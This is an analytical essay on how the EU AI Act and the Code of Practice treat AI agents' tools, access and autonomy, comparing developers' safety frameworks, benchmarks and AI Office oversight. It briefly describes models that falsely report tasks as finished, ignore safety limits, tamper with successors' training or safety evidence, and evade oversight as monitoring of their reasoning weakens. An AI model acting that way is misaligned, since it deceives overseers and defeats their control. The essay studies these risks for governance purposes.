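A company that builds a coding agent on another company's model can give it passwords to hundreds of customers' servers and let it work overnight. The AI Act requires this company to avoid the banned practices, meet any transparency rules that apply, and take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The company does not have to assess the risks of the access, keep logs or require approval for any action. The Act's duty for system providers to report serious incidents does not apply either, because it covers only high-risk systems.

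The European Commission expected about 85 percent of AI systems to face no requirements when it prepared its proposal for the Act. It made that estimate before companies widely used agents built on general-purpose models. The systems that face no requirements can include both a spam filter and an agent that can delete a company's database.

The model provider's risk assessment can cover some of the affordances that other companies add. Coding agents are common, so a provider of a model with systemic risk can foresee them and should test its model with a terminal and realistic access. The provider is much less likely to foresee that one firm will give a single agent the passwords of 300 hospitals. Its assessment also covers only systemic risks, so it might not include the loss of a single hospital's records.

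Nannini and colleagues list other EU laws that apply: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, the NIS2 Directive on the security of essential services, and the revised Product Liability Directive. For example, a hospital group whose patient records leak could have a claim under data protection law. But these laws deal with particular kinds of harm, and none imposes a general duty to examine what an agent can reach before switching it on.

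### Rules for systems, for coordination or for context

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute problems like this to the Act's assumptions that a model or system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that separate companies have clearly defined roles. An agent that gains tools and adapts its plans strains all three. The researchers also describe a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is spread over so many companies that none has a full view of the risk.

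An accident at the water utility could happen even if every company passed on accurate documentation. The model's developer did not know about the pumps, the author of the agent framework did not choose the tools, and the engineering firm expected an operator to approve each command. The utility turned off approval because there were too many requests, and it assumed the firm had tested the agent without it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address such fragmented responsibility.

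Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's basic design. They argue that an agent's legal profile depends on its field of use, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, whatever its architecture. They also think the Act already covers the risks of autonomy and tool use in principle, although agents need more detailed analysis in practice. This is a good answer to the many-hands problem for high-risk systems, because the Act makes one provider responsible for the whole agent, including its tools, and Article 25 transfers that responsibility when somebody changes the agent enough. It doesn't work for the coding agent with hospital passwords, because no company has to assess that agent as a whole.

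Another approach would be to regulate the software that coordinates agents, which assigns tasks, holds passwords and passes the model's requests to its tools. If every command to a pump goes through this software, a rule could require it to block dangerous commands, record the rest and stop the agent when something goes wrong. These controls would work with any model, whether or not it follows instructions. On a related technical point, Nannini and colleagues argue that a cybersecurity standard for agents has to address where to enforce limits on access, and they place that control outside the model.

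Finding a company to supervise is difficult. The engineering firm may write its coordinating software itself or adapt free code from the internet. The author of a free framework supplies only the mechanism and does not know that a customer will attach it to pumps. If two companies' agents deal with each other, they may share no coordinating software. Such a rule would therefore work best for large commercial agent platforms, where one operator handles the traffic of many customers. For the engineering firm, it would put a duty on the firm itself, which the Act already does if the agent is high-risk.

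There is also a case for making those who know the context responsible for it. The utility's engineers know the highest safe pressure, which valves serve the hospital and how many staff work at night. A model developer would need years to learn as much about all its customers and would have to collect sensitive information about their operations. Some customers may also compete with the developer and not want to share their plans. The Act takes this approach, giving most duties for a particular use to the provider and deployer of the system.

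But the engineers who understand the pumps may not know that the model becomes less reliable after hundreds of commands, or that it sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The documentation under Article 53 and the written agreement under Article 25 are meant to supply this information. They help only if somebody uses them to assess the agent, and outside the high-risk category the Act does not require anyone at the customer's end to do so. The argument is therefore a better reason to place a duty on the company that grants the access than to leave that company alone.

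Such a duty need not be heavy. It could require a company to list an agent's tools and permissions, identify the worst action they allow, and name a person who can stop the agent. A small firm could do this in an afternoon for a booking assistant, while an agent with access to hundreds of hospitals would need much more work. An authority would also have to check compliance, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that supervise certain AI systems.

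## How do providers and evaluators handle affordances in practice?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the Code, and each publishes a document on how it manages severe risks from its models. Most of the risk levels in these documents describe what a model can do. The companies consider tools and autonomy mainly when defining or testing those capabilities, and they write little about the products their customers build.

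### Three published frameworks

The documents differ in legal status. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents. An omission from one of these texts doesn't prove a breach of the Code, because the AI Office may hold a fuller version.

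Developers' frameworks also change quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared several of them with Measure 2.1. By July 2026, Google had updated its framework, Anthropic had rewritten its policy, and OpenAI had added the new document to its older Preparedness Framework.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
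|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels measure | Capabilities, plus risk estimates for cyber offence | Capabilities, with one level that depends on use | "Capability or usage" |
| Tools and access | In the top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Added to the model during tests | Access to sensitive assets is part of one threshold |
| Autonomy | In the top tiers, and throughout loss of control | In the level for automated AI research | Part of the same threshold as access |
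| Scale | In the choice of safeguards | In the choice of safeguards | How heavily people rely on the system |
| Expected integrations | OpenAI's own systems | Systems that people are likely to build, imitated in tests | AI companies now, government and other sensitive settings later |

OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. At Tier 1, a model gives about as much help as public sources or assists with known methods of attack. At Tier 2, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. At Tier 3, a "tool-augmented" model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The top tier for biological weapons includes a model that could complete a full production cycle if someone connected it to laboratory equipment.

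Both top tiers depend on what the model could do with the tools, so a model stays at Tier 3 even in a product that gives it no tools. This is a cautious way to treat affordances. OpenAI also regards the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may later bring out more capability.

For harmful manipulation, however, OpenAI's summary has a heading but defines no tier. The company argues that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may address this risk better than testing the model before release. This is partly reasonable, since the number of people a model reaches can only be observed once it is in use. But the Code requires tiers for each of the four specified risks, including a tier that the model has not yet reached. Google has defined a level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, for models that can substantially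 and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may also contain such a tier.

Google considers affordances when it identifies risks, but gives them less weight when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a model reaches none of the defined capability levels, Google accepts the risk regardless of how many people use the model or what tools they attach, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to severe harm. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google may consider the scope of the deployment and whether other companies' models offer the same capability with weaker safeguards.

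Under this framework, a model that falls below Google's capability level for cyberattacks would still pose an acceptable risk of cyberattack if a customer connected it to the pumps of 300 water utilities. Google's safety policies for other kinds of harm might cover a serious accident at a utility. But the framework is close to the narrow reading of Measure 4.1, in which affordances help to find risks and capabilities decide whether they are acceptable.

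One of Google's levels does depend on the setup around the model. A model reaches it when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Google expects the speedup to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from a model alone. Two companies with identical weights could therefore get different results if only one had built good research tools around the model.

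Anthropic goes further and makes access one of the criteria for a threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The measures it recommends to the whole industry include compartmentalisation, code review and restrictions on what models may do internally, all of which reduce affordances.

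A company could use a threshold like this for loss of control under the Code, since it includes a capability and Measure 4.1 allows other metrics. But tiers must be measurable, and "extensive access" has no number attached. A more measurable version might cover any model that can change the company's production software without a second person's approval.

### What prompts a new assessment

The published texts are narrower than the Code on changes after release. Under Measure 7.6, providers should write a new Model Report when a model's integrations into AI systems change materially, whoever makes those systems. OpenAI gives "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk only as an example, so a customer's integration could also count. But an employee who worked from OpenAI's summary alone would check OpenAI's own products and might miss an engineering firm's pump agent.

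The rules for six-monthly updates differ more clearly. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities and adds the word "materially". Suppose that a company lets an existing model sign in to websites with users' stored passwords, without retraining it. OpenAI's version would require no six-monthly update, because the model's capabilities are the same. On a literal reading, the Code would no longer exempt the model, because its affordances have changed. OpenAI might still update the report, but only if it judged that access to the passwords materially increased the risk.

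Google requires a further assessment of a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for these changes when it finishes a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Connecting a finished model to a payment card needs no training, so it would not prompt this check.

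Google's testing method partly makes up for this. Google tries to add suitable scaffolding and computing power to its tests so that it assesses the systems people will probably build with the model. The method works less well for unexpected tools and for a growing number of users.

### METR's sample framework

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer that follows the Code. It published one version in August 2025 and a longer one in November. METR wrote in November that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The sample is still useful as an independent reading of what the Code requires.

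METR describes affordances as "potential deployment contexts" and lists eight, including tool use, running many copies in parallel, lack of oversight, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. It does not separately list release strategy, theft of the model or the vulnerability of the surrounding society, all of which are in the Code's Appendix 1.3.3. METR lists "tool use" as both a capability and an affordance, so its lists do not distinguish a model's skill with a tool, such as a browser, from its access to that tool.

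In line with the Code's structure, the imaginary developer always assesses the four specified risks, uses affordances to choose any additional risks, and defines its tiers by capabilities. For example, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

The developer's safeguards also address affordances. It checks customers' identities before letting them use a model's advanced hacking skills. For models that could sabotage its own safety work, it limits agents' permissions and requires human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It also works with outside users who want to run such a model in critical infrastructure or the military, and may help them test their controls.

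The last commitment would help in setup C, because the model's developer and the water utility would have to discuss the pumps before the agent went into service. No Measure in the Code expressly requires such a discussion. Under the sample, though, the developer only has to do this for models above the sabotage tier, so a weaker model with the same access to the pumps would not be covered.

The November version deals with new tools more directly. Under it, the developer runs light tests before giving a model "new tools and other abilities", giving more teams access to it, or using it for significant internal operations. The developer repeats the full assessment when affordances or configurations change materially, and monitors affordances after release. METR also changed the Code's "and/or" to "and" in the exemption from six-monthly updates, so a model is exempt only if its capabilities,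 propensities and affordances have all stayed the same.

These provisions take up about a paragraph, which suggests that a developer could add affordances to its framework with little effort. Finding out what customers have connected takes more work, and developers in the sample leave most of that to monitoring.

### From tests to a product: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for the model's system card, and AISI ran it against simulated company networks. OpenAI later built its Dots agents on the model, so these test setups can be compared with a product that uses it.

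| | In the tests | In Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could reach | Simulated company networks and test content | Live websites, email and thousands of plugins |
| Who could stop it | No one stepped in during AISI's runs | Users, where they require approval |
| How long it worked | A median of 42.6 hours in successful runs on AISI's hardest network | Continuously |
| Attempts to hijack it | OpenAI measured success per attempt | An unknown number of attempts each day |

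AISI's tests made attacks easier than they would be with the product, because safeguards were off and there were no active defenders. But the tests provide little evidence about the variety of websites, messages and plugins that the agents encounter, or about users who approve requests without reading them.

Martino Lena notes that, according to the system card, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra can do. If a model solves 30 of 50 dangerous tasks, refuses 10 and fails 10, counting refusals as failures gives a score of 60 percent, and counting them as successes gives 80 percent. The higher figure is the safer estimate of capability, because a criminal may find a way round the refusals. In a product, however, refusals are also a safeguard, so a provider needs a separate measure of how often the model still refuses when it has tools and a user's instructions.

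The other choice concerns oversight. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) as the main safeguard, and stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The Code lists both lack of appropriate explainability and the level of human oversight as risk sources. If reading a model's reasoning catches fewer problems, users have to catch more of them when they approve actions, and in Dots the users decide which actions need approval.

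Martino Lena considers both choices defensible but objects that providers don't have to disclose that they made such choices. This matters most for people outside the company, who might read an 80 percent score as a plain measurement.

### What public benchmarks cover

Developers often report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) investigated how many benchmark questions concern anything on the Code's lists.

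They first looked at which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google publicly reported. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

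The researchers used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code. A question could count under several entries.

| Capability or propensity | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools | 191 |
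| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or conflicting with other AI | 0 |

Even the small numbers probably overstate the coverage. Of the 277 questions on controlling physical systems, 245 come from a benchmark about social bias, which is unlikely to show whether a model can control such systems. Most of the questions on the general tendency to act against human intentions are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions, or 0.4 percent of the total, as relevant to loss of control, and 813 of them are of this kind, leaving 31 others.

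The count does not include affordances. Prandi and colleagues define them as ways in which a model's context and uses "can enable or encourage certain outcomes", and they acknowledge that affordances are not properties of the model alone. But they labelled the questions only by capability and propensity. Multiple-choice questions would be hard to label by affordance, because they are the same whether or not the model has, for example, a payment card. To measure an affordance, testers have to change the setup and repeat the test.

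The study excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks and the confidential tests that companies run or commission, so its figures show little about how thoroughly providers test for cyberattacks in private. They do show that the scores companies most often published in 2025 were poor evidence for the assessment the Code requires, and nearly useless for Appendix 1.3.3.

Later studies measured some items on that list by changing the setup around the same model. Gringras compared scaffolds, Emmerson and colleagues put models in a simulated workplace, and AISI varied the computing budget. Tests of the model cannot measure other items, such as the number of users or the motives of attackers.

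### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office issued its first formal information requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have classified their models, prepared their documentation, and signed the Code or found another way to comply.

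Article 55 requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk, so the AI Office can ask them about affordances. A provider that answers with only test scores would leave out most of what Appendix 1.3.3 covers. The Office could then ask which tools the model had in those tests, which it has in the provider's products, and how the provider accounted for the difference.

The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers in addition to the one for downstream providers, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office could use these channels to learn things that a provider does not volunteer. For example, an employee might report that the company tested a version of the model without the tools it later shipped, and the engineering firm in setup C might report that the model ignores pressure limits after several hundred commands.

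In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed the AI Office's proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and the Office says its current views are open to change.

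Even an independent evaluator, with no financial ties to a provider, can test only the setups that the provider makes available.

The second workshop, planned for January 2027, deals with access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period, with access to models, systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. The Commission asks whether these evaluators should also see models that the company uses only internally, records of how it uses them, monitoring systems and incident reports.

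Embedding evaluators in the company would greatly improve the assessment of affordances there. From records of internal use, they could learn, for example, that a model had write access to a server for six weeks and that employees approved 98 percent of its requests within two seconds. A capability test would reveal neither fact. The evaluators could also examine models before release, when the Code does not yet require a full assessment. They would learn less about customers' products, because the developer often has no records of them.

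Evaluators' access currently depends heavily on the company. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. She also notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. The Office's workshop will collect opinions but will not by itself give evaluators a right to access.

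### What remains confidential

Companies send their full Model Reports only to the AI Office. The public sees summaries and whatever else a company chooses to publish, which can be substantial. OpenAI publishes system cards, and Google DeepMind publishes safety reports and model cards. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and aims to have independent reviewers examine them.

None of these documents has to include the Model Report's entries on affordances and assumed integrations. For example, outsiders can see that OpenAI launched Dots on an existing model, but not whether OpenAI considered this a material change.

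Companies also remove details from what they publish. Anthropic redacts parts of its Risk Reports to protect sensitive information, which it says can include the organisations it works with. This is reasonable, since naming a utility that runs an AI agent could attract attackers. But redaction can also hide where a model is used and what it can access there.

The European Commission raises this problem for embedded evaluators in its call for the January workshop. It asks on what grounds a provider might redact a report or delay its publication, and whether the published version should state what the provider removed and if the removal affects the conclusions. With such a note, the engineering firm in setup C would still not learn which tools the provider had tested, but it would know that the published conclusions depended on information it had not seen. It could then ask the provider for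 that information before connecting the pumps.
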